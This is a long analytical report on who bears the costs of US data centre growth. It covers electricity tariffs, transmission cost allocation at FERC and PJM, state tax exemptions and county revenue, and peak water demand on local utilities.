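Once the tariff applied, requests fell by about 17 GW to about 13 GW. Much of the lost demand was probably speculative, but serious developers could also have reduced their requests, decided to generate their own power or moved to another utility. AES Ohio, which serves the Dayton area, now expects more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, nearly tripling its peak, according to comments that FERC cites. The drop is therefore best read as an upper limit on the speculative demand AEP Ohio removed. The remaining 13 GW is also uncertain, since a developer can pass a financial test and still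 lose its tenant.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had supported a rival settlement with looser terms, and the industry argued that it was unfair to single out data centres when large factories impose similar costs. The commission accepted that data centres were different because of the size and speed of their requests. Judged only by who causes the costs, the companies have a point, because a steelworks that reserved 500 MW and never opened would leave the same equipment unused. The practical case for a separate tariff is that the 30 GW of requests came from data centres, not steelworks.

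The tariff mainly protects other customers from paying for unused wires. AEP Ohio does not own the power plants that supply its customers, so they pay for generation through PJM's markets. The tariff's twelve-year term is also much shorter than the working life of a transmission line, though longer than the ten years that Tucson's utility accepted for Project Blue.

### Who carries the risk of Louisiana's new plants

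Utilities in Louisiana own power plants, and their customers pay for them through regulated prices. Meta is building its largest data centre campus, nicknamed Hyperion, in Richland Parish in north-east Louisiana. To supply it, Entergy Louisiana asked the state's Public Service Commission for permission to build three gas plants with a combined capacity of 2,262 MW and an estimated cost of $3.2 billion. The commission approved the plants by four votes to one in August 2025.

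Meta's electricity contract runs for 15 years, while gas plants of this type commonly run for 30 years or more. Entergy says that Meta's payments will cover the cost of the plants during the contract. The exposure of other customers begins when it ends, and a rough calculation gives the scale. Suppose Entergy recovers the construction cost in equal yearly instalments and earns 9% a year, before tax, on whatever remains:

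- With a 30-year life, $1.6 billion is still unpaid after year 15. The charge in year 16 is $107 million of construction cost plus $144 million of return, or about $251 million.
- With a 40-year life, $2 billion is still unpaid, and the charge in year 16 is about $260 million.

Entergy Louisiana has about 1.1 million customers, so $251 million would average almost $230 each in the first year. Households would pay less than that average, because industry uses much of Louisiana's power. Fuel and maintenance would add to the cost for as long as the plants ran.

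This exposure assumes that Meta leaves and nobody else needs the plants, which is close to a worst case. Meta could renew its contract, or Entergy could use the plants to replace older ones, in which case its customers would take over plants already half paid for instead of paying for new ones. The three plants cost about $1,400 per kilowatt, and developers of gas plants have since reported prices above $2,000, so buying early may turn out to have saved money. Entergy said in March 2026 that its data centre agreements would together save its customers $5 billion, but that estimate depends on the data centres arriving and staying.

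Consumer and environmental groups, including the Alliance for Affordable Energy, argued that the contract should run for the life of the plants. They also objected to a transmission line, costing about $550 million, that all of Entergy Louisiana's customers will help pay for. Meta pays for the campus's own substation. Entergy argues that customers should share the cost of the line because it strengthens the grid for everyone. That may be true, but it doesn't establish that the other customers would have needed this line now.

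The campus's financing adds to the critics' case. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026 that Meta is a minority partner in the joint venture that owns the buildings, and rents them under an initial four-year lease that starts in 2029 and can be renewed for up to 20 years. Meta's guarantee to the bondholders covers the whole 20 years. Investors in the buildings are therefore protected for five years longer than the electricity contract lasts.

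Meta announced in July 2026 that it would expand the campus to 5 GW, with about 2 GW in use by 2030 and the rest by about 2032. The three plants cannot supply all of that. If Entergy builds more plants on the same terms, the amount at risk after year 15 will grow roughly in proportion to their cost.

### When a firm supplies itself: xAI in Memphis

A company that generates its own power can avoid much of the queue and spare other customers the cost of new plants. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, did this in Memphis, Tennessee. When it opened its Colossus data centre in a former appliance factory there in 2024, the grid could supply only a small part of the power it needed, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers for the rest.

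Aerial photographs taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center in spring 2025 showed 35 turbines with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. None had an air permit. The county health department held that portable turbines didn't need one if they stayed for less than a year. The law center argued that the federal Clean Air Act contains no such exemption for turbines of this size. It estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which would probably have made the site the largest industrial source in Memphis. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog. The nearest neighbourhoods, including the historically Black community of Boxtown, were already near a refinery, a gas power plant and other heavy industry.

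Measurements of the turbines' effect on air quality conflict. The city commissioned air tests at three places in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it tested for. The law center replied that the tests had left out ozone, the main component of smog. The tests also covered too short a time to rule out harmful peaks. University of Tennessee researchers analysed satellite data for TIME magazine and found that peak nitrogen dioxide near the site had risen by 79% since xAI arrived, although the average had risen by only 3%. Satellite data cannot easily separate the turbines' emissions from those of nearby industry, so these figures don't prove that the turbines caused the increase.

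In July 2025 the health department granted a permit for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 MW, valid until 2 January 2027. It requires pollution controls and caps nitrogen oxides at 87 tons a year. The cap is a small fraction of the law center's estimate for the turbines without controls, even allowing for the smaller number of turbines permitted. xAI could therefore have generated its own power with much less pollution if it had installed the controls first, but it would have had to start later.

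The company repeated the approach across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where it installed turbines to power a second data centre. The federal Environmental Protection Agency clarified in January 2026 that portability alone does not exempt large turbines from air permits. Mississippi's permit board approved 41 turbines at Southaven that March. In April the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued the company in federal court for running turbines there without a permit. Mississippi officials had treated those turbines as temporary and exempt. The March permit covers future operation, so it does not settle whether the earlier operation was legal.

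xAI's turbines kept some costs off Memphis electricity bills, and people living nearby bore part of the cost in the air they breathed. No electricity regulator had to weigh one against the other. The health department judged the emissions and had no say over power supply, while the local utility and the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies its power, dealt only with the campus's grid connection.

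### The federal dispute over network upgrades

Ohio and Louisiana could set terms for their own utilities, but not for the interstate lines that FERC regulates. According to FERC, PJM expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, including 30 GW from data centres. A later forecast put the 2030 peak less than 1 GW lower.

Under PJM's rules, who pays for a transmission upgrade depends on whether the customer applies to PJM directly. A customer that applies for new transmission service must pay for all the upgrades needed only because of its request. But most data centres buy electricity through a utility or supplier that already uses the grid, and the local transmission owner plans the upgrades. Everyone in that owner's zone shares the cost in proportion to their peak demand. For large regional lines, PJM spreads half the cost across its entire territory by peak demand and assigns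 the other half by modelling which zones use the line.

Buckeye Power, which supplies rural cooperatives in Ohio, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's Virginia zone, mostly from data centres, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. Buckeye's members pay part of this, so it has an interest in how the investment is attributed.

On 18 June 2026 FERC preliminarily found that PJM's rules appeared unjust because they did too little to prevent cost shifting. It issued similar orders to the other grid operators under its authority. PJM had to defend its rules or propose new ones for loads of 50 MW or more that connect at high voltage. Among other things, FERC wanted PJM to publish which local upgrades serve large loads and what they cost, so that state regulators could charge the right customers.

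FERC also proposed a standard cost recovery agreement. Whoever buys transmission service for a campus would promise a minimum payment based on the megawatts requested and post security for it. If the campus never opened or used less than planned, the buyer would still owe the minimum, and the transmission owner would credit it against everyone else's charges. The buyer is often a utility, so the data centre carries the risk only if its contract or a state tariff passes the obligation on to it.

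Some transmission owners already negotiate such agreements voluntarily. Commissioner Judy Chang warned that deals made one at a time might not protect customers well enough, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). State tariffs also have a gap. The Kansas utility commission told FERC that its minimum payments protect local ratepayers, but cannot protect them if a grid operator plans regional lines for large loads that never appear.

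Ratepayer advocates from five states told FERC in July that the order missed the main problem (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). They complained that other customers pay even when a data centre opens on time and uses everything it asked for. The advocates for Maryland, Ohio, Delaware and Illinois filed jointly, and Pennsylvania's filed separately.

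The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify 'show cause' order* gives the example of a data centre that adds 200 MW of peak demand and needs $232 million of upgrades. The upgrades cost $36 million in the first year, of which the data centre pays $21 million under PJM's rules and other customers pay $15 million, or 42%.

PJM charges every customer in a zone the same price per megawatt of peak demand. The upgrades in the example cost $180,000 per megawatt in the first year, but the figures imply that the data centre pays $105,000, so other customers pay the remaining 42%. That share depends on the example's assumptions, and the same rule would lower other customers' bills if a campus needed upgrades that cost less per megawatt than the zone's price. The assumptions don't look extreme, though. The example assumes $1.16 million of investment per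 megawatt, and Buckeye's figures for Virginia work out at $1.2 million.

FERC's cost recovery agreement would not address this gap, since it takes effect when demand falls short. FERC responds to concerns about household bills by saying that states decide how to divide transmission charges among their retail customers. That works for costs inside one utility's territory, if the state has the legal power and the data. But a Maryland regulator cannot charge a data centre in Virginia. The advocates are right about this limit, and FERC wrote in the order that it did not intend to change the regional allocation rules.

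The Maryland Office of People's Counsel had already challenged those rules in a separate complaint in May, estimating the cost to Maryland customers at $1.6 billion over ten years. The office asks FERC to find the allocation of these regional projects unjust and to set a date from which it could order refunds (Maryland Office of People's Counsel, 2026). It also points to a pledge that large data centre developers signed at the White House in March 2026, promising to pay for new power delivery infrastructure. PJM's rules can still charge part of that cost to other customers.

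WIRES, a trade group for the transmission industry, argued that making large loads such as data centres pay 100% of their grid upgrades might shift costs to retail customers in some circumstances, according to Joint Consumer Advocates (2026). FERC's usual policy lets a transmission provider charge a customer for its upgrades or its share of the existing network, whichever is higher, but not both. A campus that paid for its upgrades might therefore contribute nothing to the older grid it also uses. The advocates replied that WIRES acknowledged the risk of stranded assets but did not address it. In the Maryland example, full payment would still leave other customers $15 million better off in the first year. The WIRES objection would matter more in later years, as the upgrades lose book value and the campus's share of the existing network becomes the larger sum.

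PJM's independent market monitor filed a complaint seeking a stricter rule that would make large loads wait until the grid had enough generation and transmission to serve them. FERC denied the complaint and said it was considering the issues in other proceedings, RTO Insider reported.

Grid operators originally had until 17 August to answer the June orders but could ask for a pause of up to 90 days, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. While the answers were pending, the US Department of Energy made a rare filing at FERC. It wanted PJM to track whether each project opens, shrinks or is cancelled, so that the customers responsible for the cost of new generation pay it, according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026). The October order on PJM's curtailment plan dealt with generation shortages and did not settle the question of network upgrades.

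*Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes the proposals that five grid operators had filed by mid-November. Apart from PJM's plan for joint studies, the proposals focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own generation, and cost transparency, according to Howland. As of early December 2026, no FERC decision on them had surfaced. Even if FERC approves them, faster studies and published costs will not change who pays for a regional line. The Maryland complaint challenges that cost allocation more directly.

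## Tax exemptions and local revenue

A county that hosts a data centre can collect a great deal of property tax from it, even when people elsewhere help pay for the power lines. Local officials often cite that revenue as their main reason for approving a data centre. How much a county or state receives depends on the tax exemptions it has granted.

### How the deals work

Of the tax exemptions for data centres, state sales-tax exemptions cost the most. Servers are usually a data centre's largest purchase, and in most US states a qualifying operator pays no sales tax on them. Virginia's exemption also covers chillers, backup generators and replacement equipment, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). To qualify, an operator signs an agreement with the state's economic development agency, promising a minimum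 investment and a minimum number of new jobs.

Local governments more often offer a tax abatement, which reduces or waives a tax to attract or keep an investment. *State and Local Incentives* (Albertine and Held, 2026) describes Oregon's abatement as a temporary cut in property tax on new buildings, machinery and equipment. Google's 92% reduction in The Dalles is a property tax abatement.

Some localities negotiate a payment in lieu of tax instead. The company pays an agreed sum each year. Often a public body formally owns the site and leases it back to the company, which takes the site off the tax roll. The locality gets a predictable income, but it may receive nothing extra if the company later fills the building with more expensive machines.

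The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, disputes that equipment exemptions are subsidies. Its *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, and rightly, because a tax on equipment feeds into the price of whatever the business sells, which the state may then tax again. The Tax Foundation (2025) makes the same argument but notes that states often tie the data centre exemption to economic development targets. Because a small firm that buys the same server without meeting those targets pays the tax, the argument supports exempting all business equipment better than it supports exempting only large operators.

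### The five-year refresh

In a state with a 6% sales tax, an exemption for servers would save a hypothetical data centre campus $60 million on an initial purchase of $1 billion. If the operator replaced the servers every five years at the same price, it would save another $60 million in each of years 5, 10 and 15. The state would forgo $240 million over 20 years, even though the campus had not grown. If each generation of servers cost 25% more than the last, the total would be $346 million. A factory that bought $1 billion of machines under the same exemption and kept them for 20 years would save $60 million.

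The county's revenue also depends on how often the operator replaces its servers. Suppose the county taxes equipment at 2% of its remaining value and writes that value down by a fifth of the purchase price each year. It collects $20 million in the first year and $4 million in the fifth, for a total of $60 million, which equals what the state gives up in this example. The cycle restarts when new servers arrive. If the operator keeps its servers for seven years, the county gets nothing from them in the last two. The Virginia Department of Taxation still uses five years as a rule of thumb but notes that more companies are moving to longer replacement cycles.

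Several states badly underestimated the cost of these exemptions. Texas first expected to forgo $130 million in revenue but gave up more than $1 billion in fiscal 2025, while the cost in Illinois rose from $10 million to $370 million over four years, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks*. New campuses probably explain most of that growth so far, since many of the servers bought in the AI boom are less than five years old. Replacing those servers will add to the cost later.

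### Virginia's exemption and the 2026 budget

Northern Virginia is the world's largest data centre market, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC). The commission evaluates programmes for the state's legislature. Virginia's tax exemption for data centres dates from 2010 and expires in 2035, though some operators may keep it longer.

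Virginia's tax exemption saved data centres an average of $811.5 million a year between fiscal 2021 and 2025, JLARC staff told legislators in November 2026. They estimated that the business activity the exemption attracted generated $179.4 million a year in state taxes, or 22 cents for each dollar saved, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that JLARC's 2024 study had put the return at 48 cents. The 22-cent figure excludes local taxes, including the property taxes counties collect from data centres.

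The cost is rising fast, which the five-year average does not show. JLARC had earlier counted $2.73 billion for the first four years, and *Data center sales tax break cost state $4 billion over 5 years* (Scott, 2026) gives $4.05 billion for all five. The difference implies about $1.3 billion for fiscal 2025. Bloomberg Tax gives $1.6 billion for that year, about 16 times the initial annual projections. Operators reported $1.9 billion to the state, but that figure includes local sales tax, and officials did not check it.

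In early 2026 a Virginia Senate committee approved a budget that would have ended the state's data centre tax exemption on 1 January, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*. The industry warned that ending it could halt investment. The committee's chair, L. Louise Lucas, said of predictions that companies would leave, "I don't believe that's going to happen" (WHRO, 2026). The House of Delegates and Governor Abigail Spanberger wanted to honour the state's existing agreements with operators, and the regular session ended without a budget.

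Virginia lawmakers reached a budget agreement on 22 June, days before a possible partial shutdown of the state government. They kept the exemption and imposed a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity use, which they expected to raise about $600 million, according to WTOP's *Virginia House, Senate approve budget just days before potential partial government shutdown* (2026). A campus drawing 80 MW on average would owe about $7.7 million a year.

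Virginia refunds any revenue from its new tax on data centre electricity above $600 million in a fiscal year, in proportion to each operator's consumption, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption*. At 1.1 cents per kWh, the industry reaches that limit at about 55 TWh a year. Beyond that, the tax raises no more revenue, however much electricity data centres use. The exemption has no such limit, so its cost can keep growing.

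The legislature also told a joint subcommittee to review the exemption and recommend changes by 15 December 2026. At the subcommittee's October meeting, Delegate Vivian Watts called the industry "a Trojan horse and maybe not the gift horse we thought it was" (Kutner, 2026, *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting*) and said Virginia now had "leverage we never had before".

### Would the data centres have come anyway?

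How much revenue Virginia loses also depends on whether Watts is right about leverage. The state could have collected sales tax only from data centres that would have been built there without the exemption. If a company would otherwise have gone to Ohio, Virginia lost no sales tax on its servers and gained the other taxes the company and its workers pay. Economists call the share of investment that depends on a subsidy the "but for" percentage. JLARC put it at 90% in its 2019 review, citing stronger competition between states, and as high as 100% in a later analysis.

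The change in state revenue is then simple to write down. Call the "but for" share *b*, the state taxes that all the data centre activity generates *T*, and the value of the exemption *E*:

change in revenue = *b* × *T* − (1 − *b*) × *E*

Suppose JLARC's $179.4 million rests on its usual 90%. Then *T* is about $199 million a year, and *E* is $811.5 million.

| Investment that depends on the exemption | Yearly change in state revenue |
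|---|---|
| 90% | gain of $98 million |
| 80% | loss of $3 million |
| 50% | loss of $306 million |
| 25% | loss of $559 million |

If 90% of data centre investment would have gone elsewhere without the exemption, as JLARC estimates, the exemption would slightly increase state revenue, despite the return of 22 cents on the dollar. The 22 cents compares the taxes generated with the whole value of the exemption, including tax on servers that would have gone elsewhere. This is the right measure if the exemption is treated as cash the state could have spent on something else. But it overstates the lost revenue unless nearly all the data centres would have come anyway, in which case the true return would be below 22 cents.

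The Virginia Department of Taxation also counts local revenue, so it reaches a more favourable result. Its model projects $5.3 billion in state and local taxes over five years, against exemptions worth $3.2 billion. On those figures, the exemption raises public revenue if more than about 38% of the investment depends on it. For the state treasury alone, the threshold is about 80%. The department's model is generous because it treats existing jobs as at risk if the exemption ends and leaves out local incentives. Neither threshold includes the cost of the public services that data centres and their workers use.

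Researchers can estimate the "but for" share by asking companies, but companies have an interest in saying the exemption was decisive. Researchers can also calculate how much a subsidy reduces the lifetime cost of a site, then apply past evidence on how strongly investment responds to cost. A third method is to compare states before and after they adopt an exemption. But states often adopt one when the industry is already growing, so researchers can mistake growth that had other causes for an effect of the exemption.

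The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed the evidence on business incentives in 2018 and concluded that they change between 2 and 25% of location decisions. Data centres are probably more responsive than the average firm, because the exemption applies to their largest expense, they can serve many customers from a distance, and most competing states offer something similar. But JLARC also attributes Northern Virginia's position to its fibre network, land, nearby customers and reliable, cheap energy. The 90% estimate dates from 2019, before grid connections became so scarce. A developer that has secured several hundred megawatts in Virginia will not easily give them up to save sales tax, so 90% looks high for campuses that already have power. It may still be right for projects that have yet to choose a state.

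The effect of ending a state's tax exemption for data centres depends on what other states do. Some campuses would move if Virginia alone ended its exemption, but few would have anywhere cheaper in the country to go if every state did the same. Competition between states can therefore leave all of them with less revenue.

### Cutting back in Washington State

Washington State has cut its exemption in stages. Since 1 July 2026, operators there have paid sales tax when they replace or refurbish old servers, according to *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives* (Plautz, 2026). The governor's office expects this to raise $60 million a year. Ending the exemption for replacements is less likely to drive companies away than ending it for new campuses, because an operator replacing servers already has a building, power and staff. An operator with sites in several states could still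 install its new servers in another state.

Governor Bob Ferguson now proposes to end the remaining exemption on new data centres, which would raise more than $25 million a year if the legislature agrees, according to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*. An audit of the part of the programme that covers urban counties supports his proposal. Between 2023 and 2026 the state gave up $42.4 million there and got 53 permanent jobs and no new data centres, according to Focal News' *Washington Data Center Tax Break Delivered 53 Jobs for $42 Million* (2026). If the exemption attracted no data centres, most of that money was probably a real loss. The result is weaker evidence about the older exemption for rural counties, where land and power are cheaper.

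Other states are also reconsidering their exemptions. Of the 38 states with some data centre tax incentive, 28 considered bills in 2026 to reduce or end it, according to Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026). Ohio's governor has imposed a moratorium on exemptions. Harpel (2026), an adviser on incentives, told an Oregon committee that Arizona and Illinois had also suspended theirs.

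### What states do not publish

Good Jobs First, a watchdog group that wants states to end these tax breaks, compiles the most widely quoted national figures. According to Bloomberg's *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually* (2025), the group found in April 2025 that ten states each gave up more than $100 million a year, about $3.1 billion in total. Hardy (2026) writes in *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* that a year later Georgia, Virginia and Texas each reported losses of at least $1 billion, while 14 states disclosed no figure. The national total is therefore incomplete. It also overstates the revenue that states could recover, because it counts the full value of every exemption whether or not the data centre would have come without it.

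Estimates of forgone revenue can change abruptly. Georgia raised its projection for fiscal 2026 more than sevenfold, to $2.5 billion, according to AutoInformed's *Data center tax abatements threaten state budgets and you*. Indiana was among the 14 states without a figure until a state-commissioned report put its forgone revenue at $825 million or more since 2019, according to Focal News' *Indiana Data Centers Skirt $825 Million in State Taxes, Report Finds* (2026). Virginia publishes totals, but state law forbids officials to release figures that would identify a company, so residents cannot learn how much the operator of a nearby campus saved.

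### What host counties gain

Loudoun County, in Northern Virginia, expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from data centres this year, according to Sowers (2026), in *Virginia pushes back on data centers*. That is roughly $3,000 per resident. Data centres provide 40% of the county's tax revenue, and its economic development director credits them with "building schools and keeping taxes low", quoted in The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire*. The county can tax homes at a lower rate because data centres pay so much of the total.

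Opponents told Sowers that the state's exemptions cost much more than the property taxes data centres generate. That is doubtful for Virginia as a whole, because Loudoun's revenue alone is close to what JLARC's figures imply the exemption cost in fiscal 2025, and other counties also collect property tax.

Few places gain on Loudoun's scale. In Virginia's established markets, the industry's share of local revenue ranged from under 1% to 31%, according to JLARC figures quoted by News-Press NOW. Smaller places can still gain. In East Wenatchee, Washington, the property tax rate on one parcel fell from $9.82 per $1,000 of value in 2023 to $7.82 in 2025, which the Washington State Department of Revenue (2025) attributes to data centres joining the tax roll. The owner of a $500,000 house would pay $1,000 less a year at the lower rate. Rising property values can also lower rates in Washington, so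 data centres may not account for the whole fall.

*Texas data centers to generate $5.1B in local tax revenue* (Cobler, 2026) describes a study projecting that data centres in Texas will pay $5.1 billion a year in local taxes by 2028, while keeping billions more through tax breaks. Texas has no personal income tax, so the state itself recovers little from data centre salaries.

### Permanent and construction jobs

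Most data centres employ fewer than 50 people once open, according to the Fredericksburg Free Press's report on JLARC's 2024 study. Across Virginia, operators that used the tax exemption reported 9,395 permanent jobs in fiscal 2025, of which 1,610 were new. Their reported tax saving that year equals about $207,000 per permanent job, or $1.2 million per new one. Amazon plans to invest more than $11 billion in two Georgia counties and create at least 550 permanent jobs, according to WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*. That is about $20 million of investment per job.

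Data centre jobs pay well. Albertine and Held count 7,600 of them in Oregon, with average pay of $213,000. Even a few hundred such jobs matter in a small town, and Quincy, Washington, has about 900.

Building a data centre employs far more people than running one, but for a shorter time. A single Virginia site can have up to 1,500 construction workers at once. They leave when the campus is finished, but in a region that keeps building they may move straight to the next one, so construction work there can last for years.

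JLARC estimates that each $1 million of forgone tax generates 29 jobs. At that rate, the average yearly exemption generates about 23,500 jobs, two and a half times the permanent positions that operators reported, so the estimate must include much more than data centre staff. The other jobs are presumably in construction, at suppliers and in businesses where those workers spend their pay. The exemption produced more than four times as many jobs per dollar as Virginia's other tax exemptions, according to Cardinal News' *Data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd best incentive* (2026). The state treasury receives only a small part of the income that these jobs bring to workers and firms.

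### Who collects and who pays

Virginia's tax rules and PJM's transmission charges together leave the gains and costs with different groups.

| Group | Receives | Pays or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's state treasury | About $179 million a year from activity the exemption attracted, plus up to $600 million from the electricity tax | An average of $811.5 million a year in forgone tax, and more recently |
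| Loudoun County | $1.3 billion this year | Land, and the cost of serving the campuses |
| Virginia counties without data centres | Little or no property tax from the industry | A share of the state's forgone revenue and of grid costs |
| Electricity customers in Maryland | No Virginia tax | $1.6 billion over ten years for regional lines, by their state advocate's estimate |

A Loudoun supervisor can therefore approve a campus that benefits the county while the state and its neighbours lose money on it. In Georgia, the state's exemptions also reduce revenue for localities, which stand to lose $1.1 billion in 2026, according to AutoInformed.

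Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest using tax revenue to pay for grid upgrades or lower the bills of affected residents. They also point out that a tax on electricity use rewards efficiency, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages companies to make their demand more predictable. The capacity tax would suit an industry that uses only about half of the connection capacity it holds. Either tax could push companies towards places with lower taxes. Revenue from a state tax also goes only to that state, so Virginia could use its $600 million to help Virginians with their bills, but Maryland cannot claim any of it for the power lines its customers help to fund.

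## Measuring the burden on local water systems

By 2030, data centres could take about 1% of the water that US public systems withdraw. In Newton County, Georgia, one applicant asked for more water than the whole county used. A small share of national withdrawals can still be a large local burden because about 50,000 separate community systems supply the water. Han and colleagues cite figures showing that in 2006, when the federal government last surveyed these systems, the average one could treat only 0.72 million gallons a day more than it supplied on its busiest day. Systems serving more than 500,000 people had 9.41 million gallons a day to spare.

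### A small share of the volume and a large peak

Han and colleagues estimate both the yearly volume and the peak of water use from the 2024 reports of five large technology companies and seven firms that rent out data centre space. On average, the technology companies evaporated 0.55 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing and the rental firms 0.65 litres. The researchers multiply these rates by projected electricity use and adjust for the water that does not evaporate. They arrive at withdrawals of 80 to 150 billion gallons in 2030, or 0.6 to 1.1% of all public withdrawals. Data centres' share of public water consumption would be higher, at 4 to 7%, because they evaporate a much larger part of their water than other users do.

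The peak estimate takes three more steps:

- average withdrawals in 2030: 223 to 402 MGD
- multiplied by a peaking factor of 4.5: 1,003 to 1,809 MGD of capacity
- minus the 306 to 357 MGD needed in 2024: 697 to 1,451 MGD of new capacity

New York City supplies about 1,000 million gallons of water on an average day. The comparison shows the scale, but data centres in different regions will not all reach their peak water use on the same day.

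If companies cut their water use per kilowatt-hour by 10% a year, the new capacity needed falls to between 227 and 604 MGD. Han and colleagues reviewed 17 water projects and estimated a cost of $10 million to $40 million per MGD. At that price, the new capacity is worth $7 billion to $58 billion, or $2 billion to $24 billion with the 10% annual cuts. Local systems already have some of this capacity to spare, so construction would cost less than these totals.

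### How firm the peak estimate is

Few operators publish their peak use, so Han and colleagues worked out the peaking factor, the ratio of peak-day to average-day use, from local records. It is a little over 2 for cooling towers that run all year. For campuses that evaporate water only in hot weather, it often reaches 6 and sometimes exceeds 10. Utility bills from West Des Moines, Iowa, show that one data centre used 4.3 times its average in its peak month. Multiplying by 1.5, a regulatory minimum for converting monthly figures into daily ones, gives a peaking factor of about 6.5. Data centres served by one Northern Virginia utility had a measured factor of 10 in 2024. Microsoft asked for 700,000 gallons a day for a Wisconsin campus but expected it to average 23,000, which implies a factor above 30.

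Across Northern Virginia, the factor is only 3.5 to 3.7, because the facilities differ in design and do not all peak together. Han and colleagues add a 25% reserve to reach 4.5. Without that addition, their national figure would be about a fifth lower. The figure describes the capacity companies would reserve, which utilities have to plan for, and is not a forecast of actual use.

The amount of water used per kilowatt-hour is a bigger source of uncertainty. It ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 litres among the twelve companies. Han and colleagues estimate the new capacity at 582 to 1,262 MGD when they replace their own rates with the Berkeley laboratory's modelled rates, and at 1,767 to 3,730 MGD when they use rates from a model by Xiao and colleagues. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) reviews 31 studies and shows that the differences in how US studies are designed can change the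 national estimate about 24-fold. Many of the studies relied on data that did not represent the industry well.

That criticism applies in part to Han and colleagues. The five technology companies in their sample account for about 86% of the computing load of all such companies, but the seven rental firms account for only 22% of the load of theirs, and rental firms make up more than half of the projected new capacity. For three of the seven, the researchers had to assume what share of the business was in the United States. Their finding that the country needs hundreds of millions of gallons per day of new peak capacity is more certain than either end of their estimated range.

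### One facility against one utility

A national total cannot tell a town whether it can serve a particular campus. Akinade and colleagues propose a local measure, the Water Consumption Impact index, which divides the water a facility evaporates on its peak day by the most its host utility can deliver in a day:

index = (average withdrawal × peaking factor × share evaporated) ÷ utility's peak-day capacity

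Suppose a campus withdraws 0.5 MGD on average, has a peaking factor of 6 and evaporates 75% of its water. On its peak day, it withdraws 3 MGD and evaporates 2.25 MGD. If the utility can deliver 10 MGD, the index is 2.25/10, or 22.5%.

Akinade and colleagues present the index as a test of whether a utility can physically serve a facility, but it has two faults for that purpose. First, it discounts water that returns through the sewer, although the utility in the example must treat and pump all 3 MGD, or 30% of its capacity. Evaporation affects people downstream, but not the pumping capacity the utility needs. Second, the formula leaves out other customers' demand. In the earlier example of a hypothetical town with a 10 MGD waterworks, the campus would score only 13.5%, yet the town would be 0.3 MGD short on the hottest day.

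Akinade and colleagues calculated the index for ten US sites.

| Site and company | Index | Peaking factor | Basis of the peaking factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, Indiana (Meta) | 134% | 6.3 | Inferred from Meta's other sites |
| Council Bluffs, Iowa (Google) | 60% | 6.5 | Bills from West Des Moines |
| Mayes County, Oklahoma (Google) | 57% | 2.5 | Default |
| The Dalles, Oregon (Google) | 49% | 2.21 | Measured in the surrounding part of the network |
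| Douglas County, Georgia (Google) | 31% | 2.5 | Default |
| Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 27% | 30 | Public records |
| Botetourt County, Virginia (Google) | 14% | 2.5 | Default |
| Midlothian, Texas (Google) | 3.5% | 2.5 | Default |
| Memphis, Tennessee (xAI) | 1.3% | 4.5 | Placeholder |
| Henderson, Nevada (Google) | 0.2% | 2.5 | Default |

The 134% figure for Lebanon is a future campus's demand as a share of the 4.6 MGD the town can supply today. As a share of the 25 MGD planned for the industrial district, that demand is 25%. The campus's average use is uncertain. Its water agreement gives an average of 4 MGD and a peak of 8 MGD, a peaking factor of 2. Han and colleagues treat the 4 MGD as a placeholder and infer an average of no more than 1.27 MGD, based on Meta's existing data centres. The town must provide the 8 MGD peak whichever average is correct.

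Other scores depend heavily on one input. The peaking factor for Council Bluffs comes from a data centre in another city with another utility, and using the default of 2.5 instead would cut the score from 60% to 23%. For Botetourt County, Akinade and colleagues treat a 2 MGD reservation as average use and multiply it by 2.5. Han and colleagues describe the same 2 MGD as the capacity allocated to the first phase. If 2 MGD is the peak, the score should be about 5.5%.

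The Dalles has the best data of the ten. Google reports withdrawing an average of 1.26 MGD there, within about 6% of the city's figure, so the yearly total seems sound. The capacity figure is more doubtful. Google uses about a third of the town's water, so the town averages roughly 3.6 MGD. The index is based on a maximum delivery of 4.5 MGD, which the town would exceed on any day with use 26% above average. The true peak-day capacity is probably higher, which would lower the score.

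Akinade and colleagues also project future scores by assuming they grow 13% a year, a low estimate of national growth in data centre electricity use. At that rate, Council Bluffs and Mayes County would pass 100% in 2029 and The Dalles in 2030. These dates deserve little weight, because much of the national growth will come from new campuses elsewhere, and a utility with other customers would run out of capacity well before one facility reached 100%.

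The agreement between the two papers is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. They share an author, Shaolei Ren, a computer engineer at the University of California, Riverside, and Akinade and colleagues take their national projections, several peaking factors and some evaporation rates from Han and colleagues. The utility bills in Iowa and the measured peaks in Northern Virginia are better evidence that data centres have unusually sharp peaks.

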